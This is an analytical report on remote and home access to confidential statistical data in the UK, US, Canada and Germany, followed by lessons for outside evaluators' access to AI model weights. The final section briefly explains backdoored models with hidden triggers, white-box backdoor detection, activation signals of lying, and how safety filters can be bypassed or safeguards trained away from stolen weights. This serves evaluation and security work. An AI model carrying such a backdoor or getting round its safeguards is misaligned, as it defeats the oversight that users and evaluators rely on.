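IAB is the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. Its data come from the agency's administration and from employers' notifications to the social insurance system, so they fall under social law. Here, too, the usual route for outside researchers allows only factually anonymous data to be transmitted.

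However, a separate provision, Section 75 of the tenth book of the Social Code, allows the transmission even of social data that are not anonymous. In theory, IAB could therefore show formally anonymous records on a remote desktop without a change in the law.

In practice this would be very cumbersome. The researcher has to justify the need at length, IAB and the Federal Ministry of Labour review the request together, and the data must fit that one project exactly. IAB's research data centre is instead set up to prepare standard, fully documented datasets that many projects can use and cite. Vom Berge and colleagues therefore rule out this route for the centre on procedural grounds, not because of concerns about the security of the connection.

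### What the German Data Forum recommended

RatSWD had argued for remote access before the pandemic, in a full report published in German in 2019. An English summary, *Remote Access to data from official statistics agencies and social security agencies*, followed in April 2020. RatSWD recommended that research funders support pilot projects and that the Interior Ministry seek a change to section 16(6) so that researchers could use formally anonymous data by remote desktop. It also recommended that the agencies, researchers and data protection specialists soon begin testing with data that were already anonymous enough, without waiting for the law to change.

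The official explanation accompanying the amendment would matter too, because the Act does not define secure access. RatSWD wanted remote desktops to be as secure as guest workstations, "not in detail but in the overall assessment". Under that standard, an agency could do without the supervisor if its other controls were strong enough, which is also the approach of the Five Safes framework. The commentary's test of functional equivalence leaves much less room to replace the supervisor with other controls.

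RatSWD argued that 16 years of German research data centres, and wider use of remote desktops abroad, had shown that researchers are generally responsible. It placed the duty to prevent misuse on their institutions, which sign the contracts. An institution whose researchers misused data would seriously damage its reputation and could lose the access its work depends on. RatSWD noted that Scandinavian contracts allow the agency to shut out a whole institution, and considered such sanctions highly effective.

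The argument about incentives is reasonable, since a university has far more to lose than an individual researcher does. But RatSWD's summary gives no figures on misuse, and the threat of exclusion is a weak deterrent for anyone who does not expect to be caught. The recommendation still deserves some weight because data producers hold half the seats on the council.

In *Make research with data from official statistics agencies and social security agencies* (2020), a press release of 29 April, RatSWD repeated that remote access to official statistics would need a change in the law, while access to social insurance data mainly needed workable procedures. It expected IAB to be the first to offer remote access. IAB built a remote desktop, but six years later still could not use it to show researchers the full records.

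### Two ways to keep the data factually anonymous

Both IAB and the statistical offices eventually built remote desktops under the existing law. They could do so because factual anonymity depends not only on what a file contains but also on who uses the data, where they work, what else they know and what their contract forbids. A research data centre loses control of a file once a university downloads it, so it must remove a lot of detail first. Users of a remote desktop cannot take records out or add other data without permission. This makes it harder to identify anyone, so the centre can leave in more detail and still treat the data as factually anonymous.

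The statistical offices made coarser versions of their standard datasets. They offer more than 90 statistics and began with two of the five most popular.

One dataset covers nearly all inpatient hospital treatment in Germany, case by case, for 2008 to 2023. Visitors to a guest workstation can use up to 78 variables, but the remote version has 47. The offices replaced the hospitals' identities with codes, grouped some values into bands and capped age at 90 so that very old patients do not stand out. The smallest region is a federal state, so researchers can still compare Bavaria with Saxony but not neighbouring districts.

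The other is the microcensus, an annual survey of one per cent of households, with data from 2018 onwards. Because it is a sample, an intruder who finds a matching record cannot be sure it belongs to the person they are looking for, so the offices could keep more detail. The remote version divides Germany into about 150 areas of around 500,000 people each, whereas the downloadable file identifies only the 16 states. The remote version also contains the full sample.

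The offices have not produced remote versions of their business statistics. To make firms factually anonymous, they would have to remove so much information that the data would be useless for many research questions. ONS described the same problem with its own company data in 2005.

IAB instead kept the structure of its datasets but scrambled the most sensitive values, so that researchers see false ones. These include a firm's district and detailed industry, and a person's home district, nationality, detailed occupation and month of birth. IAB swaps most of these values at random between records within a broader group. For example, a firm in one Bavarian district may appear in another, but not in Hamburg. IAB takes firms' size into account to avoid turning a large factory into a type of business that is normally tiny. For commuters, it tries to preserve the rough relationship between home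 and workplace.

For instance, an economist comparing wages between districts can write and test her code on the remote desktop, where her results will be correct for whole states but wrong for districts. She then uploads the code to JoSuA, which runs it on the original records and shows her a preview of the results. If a district still looks odd, she cannot inspect its original records from her office and may have to visit a guest workstation.

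This combination of remote desktop and remote execution explains why IAB can offer a dataset on firms when the statistical offices cannot. The published results come from the original data, so scrambling the version on screen does not distort them. However, the scrambled version still shows the correct state and broader industry group, and a dominant employer might be recognisable from those and its size.

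Each approach takes a lot of work. The statistical offices need a separate anonymisation plan for every dataset. IAB can apply its method to nearly all its administrative data, but survey questions change from wave to wave, so it would have to revise the plan each time. Both centres also considered tailoring the data to each project, which would have suited more researchers but taken even more work.

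### Office access only

IAB's remote desktop started with two datasets (FDZ-IAB, *New data access mode*) and now has four. The centre's reasons for building it included travel costs, time wasted waiting for results and the expense of running access points (Dummert, *Access to confidential data*, 2026), all of which existed before 2020.

Neither system allows home access, even on a laptop that belongs to the institution. The two differ in several other respects:

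| | Statistical offices | IAB |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible institutions | Research institutions in the European Union | Research institutions in Germany |
| Login | Password and a code from a small device | Password and a code from an app |
| Software | R and Stata | Stata |
| Records on screen | Real values, with less detail | Original structure, with some false values |
| Source of publishable results | The records on screen | The original records |

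The ban on home access is a condition of the contract between the centre and the institution. The Federal Statistical Act does not mention homes, but whether data are factually anonymous depends partly on where they are used, so a centre that allowed home access might have to remove more detail. In 2020 some centres let people use downloaded files at home, but those files already contained much less detail.

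The institution must secure the building or the offices where people use the data, and supervise the computers. It must keep its firewall, virus protection and operating system up to date, and tell the centre promptly if its arrangements change. Researchers must lock or minimise the screen whenever someone else might see it. Suggested precautions include privacy filters, partitions and single offices, but there is no general requirement for a locked room like those Statistics Netherlands once inspected.

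Both centres wrote these requirements as a fixed list of minimum standards, so an institution only has to commit to meeting them rather than draft its own security plan and negotiate it with the centre. This may avoid some of the delay British researchers experienced while their universities applied to ONS.

The contract names the project and limits how long access lasts. Only people named in the contract, or added later in writing, may use the data. Even trying to identify someone is a breach. Penalties range from a warning to permanent exclusion of the institution. An institution that acted deliberately or with gross negligence may also have to pay a fine. So German centres already have the sanction that RatSWD admired in Scandinavia.

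To deter copying from the screen, the statistical offices now use software that blocks screenshots, video streaming and programs that record keystrokes. They also display a watermark in five places, showing the user's account name and login time. Someone could still photograph the screen with a phone, but the watermark would identify the account. The watermark helps only if the photograph is discovered, and it doesn't protect against copying numbers by hand.

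To get results out of the statistical offices' service, users put their output in an export folder and phone or email the staff. Only staff can retrieve it, and they check it and send it on if it is safe. IAB allows no exports from its remote desktop, so researchers have to get publishable results through JoSuA. This also prevents anyone from accidentally publishing results based on the scrambled values.

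### Austria changes its law

Austrian law has provided for remote access since 2022. German researchers now often cite Austria as a model, alongside the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, whose systems are much older.

The economists' association Verein für Socialpolitik (2026), in *Stellungnahme des Vereins für Socialpolitik zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes*, attributes the founding of the Austrian Micro Data Center to the EU's Data Governance Act, which called for a central information point on public data. The pandemic may therefore not have been the reason for Austria's reform. Citing Austria's example, the association suggests that Germany could accredit public universities automatically. It would also like Germany to copy Austria's special funding scheme for research, because it worries that high fees could otherwise undo much of the benefit of a German reform.

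### The draft Research Data Act

RatSWD called for a German Research Data Act in October 2021. The research ministry's first draft, dated 22 December 2025, came out on 15 January 2026, and the ministry circulated a revised version on 11 November 2026. That version is still a ministry draft, in its second round of coordination between ministries, according to forschungsdaten.info's *BMFTR*. The cabinet must approve it before parliament can vote on it.

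The bill would create a German Centre for Microdata to link records from different public bodies for individual research projects. Approved researchers would work with the linked data through controlled, secure remote access, according to RatSWD (2026). This might not include access from home, since neither of Germany's two current remote systems allows it.

The existing research data centres would continue their work. *Einschätzung des IAB zum Forschungsdatengesetz (FDG)* (Crome, Fitzenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the new centre as a "custom shop" for special requests, not a supplier of standard datasets. Many researchers need only a standard dataset, such as the hospital statistics, so the important question for them is whether the law will also let the statistical offices show formally anonymous records outside a secured area. RatSWD welcomes the bill's amendments to the Federal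 Statistical Act, which would give the Federal Statistical Office a research mandate and clearer rules on providing data.

The first draft would also have obliged public bodies to supply data and let the new centre decide on researchers' requests, consulting the data owners "when needed". Crome and colleagues objected that the centre might promise data that did not exist or that nobody could deliver in time. They wanted it to get the data owner's approval before answering the researcher. Their practical concern is justified, but depending on such approvals can badly stall a new service, as happened with Britain's Integrated Data Service.

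They also noticed that the first draft would, oddly, have placed fewer restrictions on IAB's data once the centre had combined them with another body's data. By law, IAB's data are available only for research on the labour market, occupations and basic income support. Under the first draft, a researcher could have used them after linkage to study health, even if the other body's data had nothing to do with health. That draft did not yet contain its planned changes to social law. The November version adds them and extends the bill to health data.

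The main German science organisations broadly supported the new version but asked for some changes, according to forschungsdaten.info's *Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen*. RatSWD is pleased that the centre could now keep data for up to 50 years instead of 10, because other researchers could then check published results.

The data protection authorities of the German states are more critical (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2026). In their statement of 25 November, they welcome the idea of a regulated centre, a duty of research secrecy backed by criminal penalties, and people's right to object, without giving a reason, to the use of their data. But they had already considered 10 years too long without a better justification, and the revised draft allows 50. They also want an independent panel to help review applications, and have doubts about using people's tax numbers to link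 their records.

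## How the agencies judged the risk, and what is known about breaches

The table compares the five cases. Scotland and the UK Data Service have separate rows because they relied on different kinds of permission.

| | Before 2020 | Emergency measure | Scale | Main conditions | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | Safe rooms; office access through some employers | Home access for important or urgent projects | About 200 projects connecting remotely in 2021, from homes and offices | AOC agreement, employer's computer and VPN, data owner's consent | Home access to Level 3 data through approved employers |
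| Scotland's National Safe Haven | Safe rooms; office access for some projects | Temporary home access, project by project | No published figure | Amended panel approval and data sharing agreements | Remote access common, but depends on the project and data |
| UK Data Service | Office access | Home access through the office computer | No published figure | Consent of data owner and institution, security course | Home access on application, with an institution's computer |
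| US Census Bureau | Safe rooms | Wider pilot of home access | No published figure for home users | Sworn status, suitable workspace, training, audits | Home access for some researchers and projects |
| Statistics Canada | Safe rooms | Loaned laptops, remote execution, automated tables | 15 laptop users, 10 remote execution projects, 25 free accounts | COVID-19 work for laptops; two data sources for remote execution | Office or home access to about 80% of datasets |
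| Germany | Guest workstations, remote execution, downloads | More remote execution; some downloaded files used at home | 27 of 29 centres closed their workstations for part of 2020 | No formally anonymous records outside secured areas | Office access to less detailed or partly scrambled data |

### Four arguments for home access

None of these agencies seems to have published a formal assessment of the risk of home access. Ritchie found no UK service that had explicitly stated how it rebalanced its risks and controls when it changed its policy. But the agencies that allowed home access relied on much the same four arguments: the data never leave the server, training and legal duties can replace a supervised room, delaying urgent research also does harm, and the most sensitive data can stay in safe rooms.

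ONS's publications at the time were mostly cautious. In spring 2020 it warned users that it must not "create an unacceptable risk to data confidentiality". It justified its exceptions by citing the importance and urgency of the work, and did not claim that a home was as safe as an office.

The more confident case for home access came later, when Ritchie interviewed the UK's secure data services in 2022. The services agreed that researchers generally act appropriately and follow instructions, and that nobody had reported a risk to confidentiality. In 2024 he wrote that remote and home working had greatly increased productivity "with no evidence for an increase in risk". ONS could not have known this in April 2020, so it is a reason to keep home access but does not explain why ONS first allowed it.

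The argument that the data never leave the server is strongest for accidents, because researchers using a remote desktop have no file of records on their own computers to lose with a laptop or upload by mistake. UK Biobank, a large health research database that is not run by a statistical agency, shows what can happen when researchers do hold files. Times Higher Education reports that until very recently they could apparently download data on individual participants. In 2026 the Guardian revealed that approved researchers had repeatedly put confidential health data online by mistake, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*.

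However, results do leave the server. Researchers export about 225,000 files a year, according to *Årsrapport 2021* (2022), the annual report of Statistics Denmark's research service. The agency must check 10% of them, and also checks some selected by special criteria. A researcher could therefore export individual records by mistake, and staff might not notice. This risk is the same whether the researcher is at home or in the office. The screen image also leaves the server, which is why German law treats showing a record as transmitting it.

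Convenient access may even reduce the amount of material that leaves the secure system. Before the pandemic, UK Data Archive's *Secure Data Service* argued for letting researchers connect from their own institutions, partly because they would be less tempted to move data to a familiar desktop. The services Ritchie interviewed said that home working had led to fewer requests for outputs. He thinks screen sharing helps, because colleagues can discuss an unfinished table without exporting it.

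Screen sharing is also a good test of the claim that training and legal obligations can replace a supervised room. All the UK services with remote desktops let accredited researchers share screens with each other, but none had a formal policy on it. In theory, a researcher could show the data to someone without permission. Ritchie sees no evidence that researchers do this, and argues that they value screen sharing too much to risk losing it. But he also reports an expectation that they would ignore a ban, and says the services avoided one because they could not monitor or enforce it.

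This weakens the claim that researchers follow instructions. It suggests they follow rules that make sense to them and may ignore the rest. Ritchie expects the same response to rules that tie researchers to one home address. An agency can probably rely on researchers not to sell data or look up their neighbours, but it has less reason to assume they will follow every detailed rule about where they sit and who is nearby.

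Unlawfully disclosing personal information held by ONS is a criminal offence, as University of Plymouth's *Security and Usage Policy for ONS Secure Room and Remote Access* reminds users, but someone who photographs the screen at home is unlikely to be caught. Statistics Denmark no longer considers it enough for users to sign a contract once. Since October 2023 every user has also had to pass a yearly test on the data security rules, according to its *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2023* (2024).

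ONS documented the harm from delay better than the other arguments, because it asked applicants to describe what would happen if their project had to wait. Avoiding delay was a good reason for an exception while the rooms were shut, but it is a weaker reason for permanent home access, because researchers can now book a safe room or a SafePod and keep working, though they may lose some time. The case for permanent access depends more on everyday productivity. Ritchie mentions less travel, work in short spells and outside office hours, and better access for disabled researchers and those with little time. No agency appears to have put a figure on these benefits or on the risk, so agencies had to weigh them by judgement.

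Keeping the most sensitive data in safe rooms limits the damage if the other arguments turn out to be wrong. Bishop and colleagues, who want more remote access across Europe, still expected secure facilities to remain essential for the foreseeable future. But agencies disagree about which data are too sensitive for remote access. According to Ritchie, HM Revenue and Customs (the UK tax authority) and Northern Ireland's statistical agency still required researchers to visit a secure room in 2024. In the United States, researchers can work from home with most of the Census Bureau's datasets that contain tax information. The two countries have similar records and technology, so the decision must depend partly on each data owner's attitude to risk.

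### Deliberate intruders or honest mistakes

Part of the disagreement is about whether the agency should guard against an intruder who looks for a particular person in the data or an honest researcher who exports the wrong file or leaves the screen visible. Locked rooms, cameras and less detailed data help against intruders, while training, simple rules and output checks help more against honest mistakes.

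Ritchie and several co-authors think agencies worry too much about intruders when the users are approved researchers. Hafner, Lenz and colleagues say planners rely too heavily on theoretical models, use inappropriate scenarios, plan for the worst case and are unwilling to consider the evidence. They argue that when the users are scientists, a range of procedural and technical controls protects confidentiality best, and most research on statistical disclosure control has little or no value.

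Ritchie's *Spontaneous recognition* applies similar reasoning to the fear that a researcher will accidentally recognise someone in the data and tell others. He considers the risk negligible and thinks the fear has led to excessive restrictions, particularly on business data. Part of his argument is that agencies already plan for deliberate attacks, and that those plans cover accidental recognition well enough. He accepts the need to plan for intruders but objects to further restrictions aimed at accidental recognition.

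Data owners who refuse home access have published much less. Ritchie reports that they do not see the benefits and are keen to restrict access, but he is describing his opponents' position. The U.S. Census Bureau states the concern more clearly in its handbook for researchers, warning that publishing confidential records, even inadvertently, "would most likely reduce cooperation with data collection programs". If people stop answering surveys after a leak, this harms every project that uses those surveys, including those whose researchers made no mistake.

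This is a serious argument even without malicious intruders, since a careless researcher could damage public trust just as badly. But it does not show that a safe room is necessary. To show that, an owner would also need to know roughly how likely a leak is at home and in a room, and how the public would react. Planning only for the worst case leaves these questions out, and could justify refusing access in rooms too, because visitors can remember what they see.

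The incentives also favour refusal, because the data owner takes much of the blame for a leak while most of the benefits of easier access go to researchers and the public. In a separate paper on administrative data, Ritchie concludes that evidence-based decisions are still a minority approach because they challenge how the public sector makes decisions and make the risks more explicit. An official who approves home access has to accept a small risk openly, whereas the research lost through a refusal is easy to overlook.

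The UK Biobank case offers evidence for both sides. The uploads were accidental, but about a month after the Guardian's report, UK Biobank data was listed for sale online. Wonkhe's *Data security is a question of trust* attributes this incident to three accredited researchers at recognised institutions in China, and argues that the systems had worked as designed. If that attribution is right, vetting failed to prevent what looks like deliberate misuse. According to Becaris Publishing's *UK Biobank data breach raises renewed questions*, UK Biobank said there was no evidence that anyone had identified a participant. It still suspended all access to its research platform while it added safeguards, including a limit on the size of exported files.

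This is good evidence against relying on approved people alone, and it supports the owners' view that a few users can cause serious disruption for everyone else. It was not a failure of home access, because the files had left UK Biobank's control and the researchers' location made no difference.

### What the public accepts

Studies of public opinion only partly support data owners. ADR UK's *Trust, Security and Public Interest* (2020), a review of earlier research, found that people broadly favour research with administrative data if the benefits outweigh the risks. Their judgement depends on the data, the research question, the safeguards and who gets access. These attitudes had changed little over more than a decade.

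In 2022 DARE UK, a publicly funded programme to improve the UK's systems for sensitive data, published a dialogue with members of the public, *Building a Trustworthy National Data Research Infrastructure*. According to Genomethics' publication of the same name, participants were surprised at how long and difficult getting access to data can be, and wanted the process improved so that the public would benefit sooner. They also felt that the public knew too little about data research, and wanted data holders and researchers to explain more about what they do.

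A survey in south-east Scotland asked people which conditions they wanted in place before researchers could use their health data. The most popular were removing identifying information, banning the transfer of data to other organisations, using contracts to limit the data to agreed purposes, and allowing access only in a secure IT environment, according to DARE UK's *Public perspectives on the use of health data in research and innovation* (2022). A secure IT environment could mean either a safe room or a remote desktop, so the survey does not show whether people would object to researchers working from home.

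These findings make it hard to argue that the public wants as little access as possible. But people who support research in general might still object to a researcher viewing their tax return from home. An agency that cites public trust when refusing home access could ask people whether they would object.

### What happens after a breach

Breach procedures show which kinds of misconduct agencies expect. The Census Bureau's current procedures date from 8 December 2020, when its home access pilot was running. A breach includes unauthorised access to, or inspection of, confidential information, as well as its release. If a researcher's flatmate read records over her shoulder, that would be a breach even if the flatmate told nobody.

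Anyone who suspects a breach involving personally identifiable information must inform the Bureau's computer incident team within one hour. For other confidential data, such as business records, the researcher has one business day to tell a manager. Plymouth, like Surrey, gives ONS users 24 hours to tell the university.

The Bureau then investigates whether the breach was deliberate and whether the researcher reported it or someone else discovered it. The penalties depend on whether the information was confidential. Suppose a researcher emails a regression table to a colleague before staff have checked it. If the Bureau would have approved the table, a first offence brings a suspension and a formal warning, a second brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the table reveals confidential information, the researcher immediately loses sworn status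 and may face a lifetime ban or prosecution, even for a first offence.

Two or more breaches within 12 months can also lead the Bureau to close the research data centre involved, temporarily or permanently. This gives the host university a strong reason to prevent breaches but may discourage people from reporting them. The procedures do not mention home access, so it is unclear whether a breach in someone's home would count towards closing the centre that supports them.

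Statistics Denmark distinguishes more sharply between carelessness and intent. Its *Sanction rules* class a thoughtless act or accident as minor, for example if a user identifies someone while trying to fix a problem in the data, and a conscious attempt to identify a person or firm as severe. After a first minor breach, the user and the project lose access until the agency has approved the institution's report on what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. A first severe breach brings a three-month suspension. Further breaches within two years bring tougher penalties, which can extend to the whole institution.

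Users must report their own breaches, and doing so counts in their favour. In 2024 Statistics Denmark also relaxed its penalties, so a minor breach no longer immediately shuts out the whole institution. This should make it easier for people to admit mistakes. It could also raise the number of recorded breaches even if users commit no more of them, which would make comparisons over time harder.

### What the incident record can show

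There appears to be no published comparison of breach rates at home and on site for any of the five cases from 2020 to 2026. The best direct evidence comes from the UK services, which told Ritchie in 2022 that nobody had reported a risk to confidentiality from home working. This is useful because the group included most of the UK's general-purpose services, and they would have known about any serious incident that came to light. But they were describing the safety of their own work, and Ritchie does not say how many projects, users or hours the statement covers.

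The UK's Research Accreditation Panel reviews these services' security controls every year but does not count incidents. In December 2023 the assessors rated nine of the ONS service's control areas as mature and six as capable, the lower of the two ratings, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 7 December 2023* (2023). Northern Ireland's research support unit, which still required visits to a room, had fifteen mature areas and two capable ones. The Edinburgh computing centre behind Scotland's National Safe Haven, where home access was common, had thirteen and two, so the ratings do not show that services with rooms are better run.

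The panel also noticed that services commonly lacked management information, and asked for more attention to this in the 2024 reviews. The minutes do not specify whether the information would include breaches. If services recorded where each user was working when a breach occurred, the panel could begin to compare home and on-site use.

Other records have different gaps. The Census Bureau's handbook gives detailed procedures but no count of breaches. Statistics Denmark includes a section on breaches in its annual reports, but it already allowed home access before 2020, so its figures cannot show the effect of moving researchers from data centres to their homes during the pandemic. A freedom of information request to ONS in 2026 covered malicious emails, ransomware and successful intrusions between 2022 and 2025. Those are mainly attacks by outsiders, so even a complete answer would not show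 how many approved researchers had broken the rules.

### How much a clean record would prove

Even a reliable report of no incidents would leave a lot of uncertainty. As an illustration, suppose that 200 projects each run from home for a year, that they are independent of one another, and that none has an incident. If the chance of an incident is *p* per project per year, the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 200 times. The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

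(1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5% a year. At that rate, one would expect three incidents among the 200 projects, but there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. If all 868 current projects reported by ONS (2026) were run from home and had incidents at that rate, there would be about 13 incidents a year. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, because the calculation gives only an upper limit.

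With no incidents in a larger record of 868 project-years, the upper limit would fall to about 0.35%. But showing that home access is as safe as a room would take much more data. If the true rates were 0.5% a year in a room and 1% at home, a study would need about 4,700 project-years in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than five years of the entire ONS service for each setting.

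Projects are also not fully independent. Forty projects at one university may share a network, a liaison officer and a misunderstanding of the rules. They provide less information than forty projects at forty universities, so the true upper limit would be higher than the simple calculation gives.

Undetected breaches are a bigger problem, because a service's logs cannot show whether someone photographed the screen or whether a researcher's partner read it. If only half of all incidents came to light, a clean record over 200 project-years would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 3% per project-year. If only one in ten did, the limit would be about 15%. The real share is unknown, but some leaks clearly go untraced, as at the US National Center for Health Statistics.

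The share may also differ between settings. A supervisor in a safe room might notice a visitor holding up a phone, but nobody would notice this at home. More breaches could then be recorded in safe rooms than in homes, even if fewer took place there.

Agencies and data owners also selected which projects could be done outside the rooms. ONS chose projects partly by urgency, but data owners could withhold whatever worried them most. The Census Bureau at first excluded tax data and still requires newcomers to start in a centre. Statistics Canada keeps about a fifth of its datasets on site. A good record for home access would therefore apply mainly to less sensitive data and to researchers and institutions that had already passed extra checks.

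A simple comparison of incident rates in the room and at home could be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary projects have an incident rate of 0.5% a year in a room and 1% at home. More difficult projects, with very detailed data, have a rate of 4% and always stay in the room. If half the projects in the room are ordinary and half are difficult, the room's overall rate is 2.25%, compared with 1% at home. Home access looks less than half as risky, even though it doubles the risk for every project that moves.

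A fairer comparison would use similar projects in both settings. ONS may be able to make one. Some researchers with Level 3 data work at home, while others use a SafePod or a safe room because their employer has no AOC agreement. The two groups' employers might still differ in how well they manage security, so ONS would have to allow for that.

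## What the experience implies for outside access to AI model weights

Statistical agencies had approved their researchers well before the pandemic, so the argument in 2020 was mostly about where they could access the data from. AI developers are still working out which outsiders should have access and how much of a model to show them.

### What a chat window cannot show

Most outside testers put questions to a model and read its answers, which evaluators call black-box access. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

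*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what testers gain from deeper access. Suppose a model would give a short but dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester using a chat window would probably never see it, but one who can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Testers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, which helps them find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could answer it. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, may contain a pattern associated with lying even when the answer looks honest.

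Backdoors are perhaps the clearest case. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a tester who can only chat with the model would have to guess that trigger. White-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), although a thorough audit of a model with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters takes a lot of computing power.

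Researchers can do much of this without holding a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues describe white-box tools that work through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests to the developer's servers, where the weights remain. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines white-box access more broadly, as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. The two definitions differ much as viewing a record on a remote desktop differs from having the file.

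### What outsiders get in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals (grey-box and white-box access) as "currently highly limited", and says that third parties depend on the developer's discretion even for lesser forms of access.

Government institutes have had better access to AI models than most outsiders, though such access need not include the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) promised the institute access to its proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research. In the United States, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to new models for security testing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US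 government early access*.

These arrangements also depend on each developer's goodwill. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic had not explained the decision. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

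Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Evaluators can run existing tests in that time but can seldom design new ones.

One trial suggests that a developer and an outside evaluator don't have to show each other everything. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK institute to place a model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. Each party could approve or refuse the computations.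 Once everything was in place, the evaluation took under two hours, though the largest models would need a bigger set-up. This was still black-box testing, because the institute learned only how the model answered, so the trial is better evidence for mutual secrecy than for research on model internals.

American politicians now want more outside scrutiny of AI companies. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

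The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before the company deployed them, even internally. Two rival bills rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In a press release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and "an outside set of eyes".

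Where an evaluator works and how much of the model they may inspect are separate questions. An evaluator at the company's headquarters might have only a chat window, while one working remotely could be reading the model's activations.

No published plan for outside access to weights appears to be modelled on statistical research data centres. Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries, where inspectors use document review rooms, escorts and accounts that expire. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) comes closest. It proposes that developers train AI on hazardous biological data inside secure research environments that follow the Five Safes, and it would forbid exporting the raw weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data.

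Some research data centres already handle model weights as research outputs. A model trained on patient records may reveal something about the patients, and *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that simulates attacks on a trained model so that staff can assess this risk before releasing the model. Staff at these centres worry that the weights will reveal confidential information, whereas a frontier developer worries about losing control of the weights themselves.

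### What carries over

A safe room adds little protection when the data or model sits on a distant server whether or not the researcher is in the room. The US Census Bureau's terminals held no data even before the pandemic. Frontier models similarly run on large clusters of processors, usually in another building, so a visitor to the developer's office would also reach them over a network. The room still allows control over the space in front of the screen, where the main worry for microdata is that someone will photograph the screen.

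Weights are too large for that worry to matter much. Take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each byte takes two characters to write out, one screen holds 2,500 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,500 bytes per screen = 400,000,000 screens

Someone photographing a screen nonstop, once per second, would need more than 12 years to copy the whole model. A ban on phones, which the Census Bureau applies to home workspaces, would therefore do almost nothing to protect the whole model. The remote display is itself a data channel, so limiting outgoing data matters more than securing the room. A camera could still capture smaller secrets, such as a note on how to get past a safety filter, which fits in one picture. Charnock and colleagues list weaknesses of this kind among the things evaluators could leak.

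Developers can also grade access by asset, as Statistics Canada does with its confidentiality scores. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
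| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

Under this scheme, evaluators see more of a model as it becomes more capable, which is also when a thief would most want it. Statistics Canada, by contrast, makes access less convenient as files become more sensitive. The levels specify what evaluators can see and leave the conditions of access to other safeguards. A developer that offers AL3 therefore needs a second scale for where evaluators work, who is admitted and how much data may leave.

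Institutions can share liability for AI evaluators much as British universities do for economists. Hurel and colleagues assign each of their proposed safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. An evaluation company may have even more reason than a university to avoid losing access, because it could lose its whole business, whereas a university would lose only some of its research. But the evaluator may have fewer resources. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) counts institutional backing among the things that make people safe. A university can pay damages, discipline staff and run a security department. A non-profit with 30 employees could promise to accept liability for a stolen frontier model, but it could not be expected to cover the loss.

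The Census Bureau's requirement that newcomers start on site would also work well for access to model weights. Evaluators could do their first project at the developer's office, where staff would see how they handle credentials and whether they follow instructions, and then work remotely. A week with each model is too short to repeat this probation every time, so approval would have to belong to the person, as ONS accreditation does, and carry over from one model to the next. Ideally other developers would recognise it too. At present evaluators have to negotiate with each company, although common standards for evaluations are starting to appear.

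### Where the comparison fails

A leaked table exposes the people in that table. Someone who copies a model's full weights has the entire model, can keep it indefinitely, and can train away its safeguards. Newer models will overtake the stolen one, whereas a medical record can stay sensitive for a lifetime. But the stolen model can still do the same harm years later that it could do on the day of the theft.

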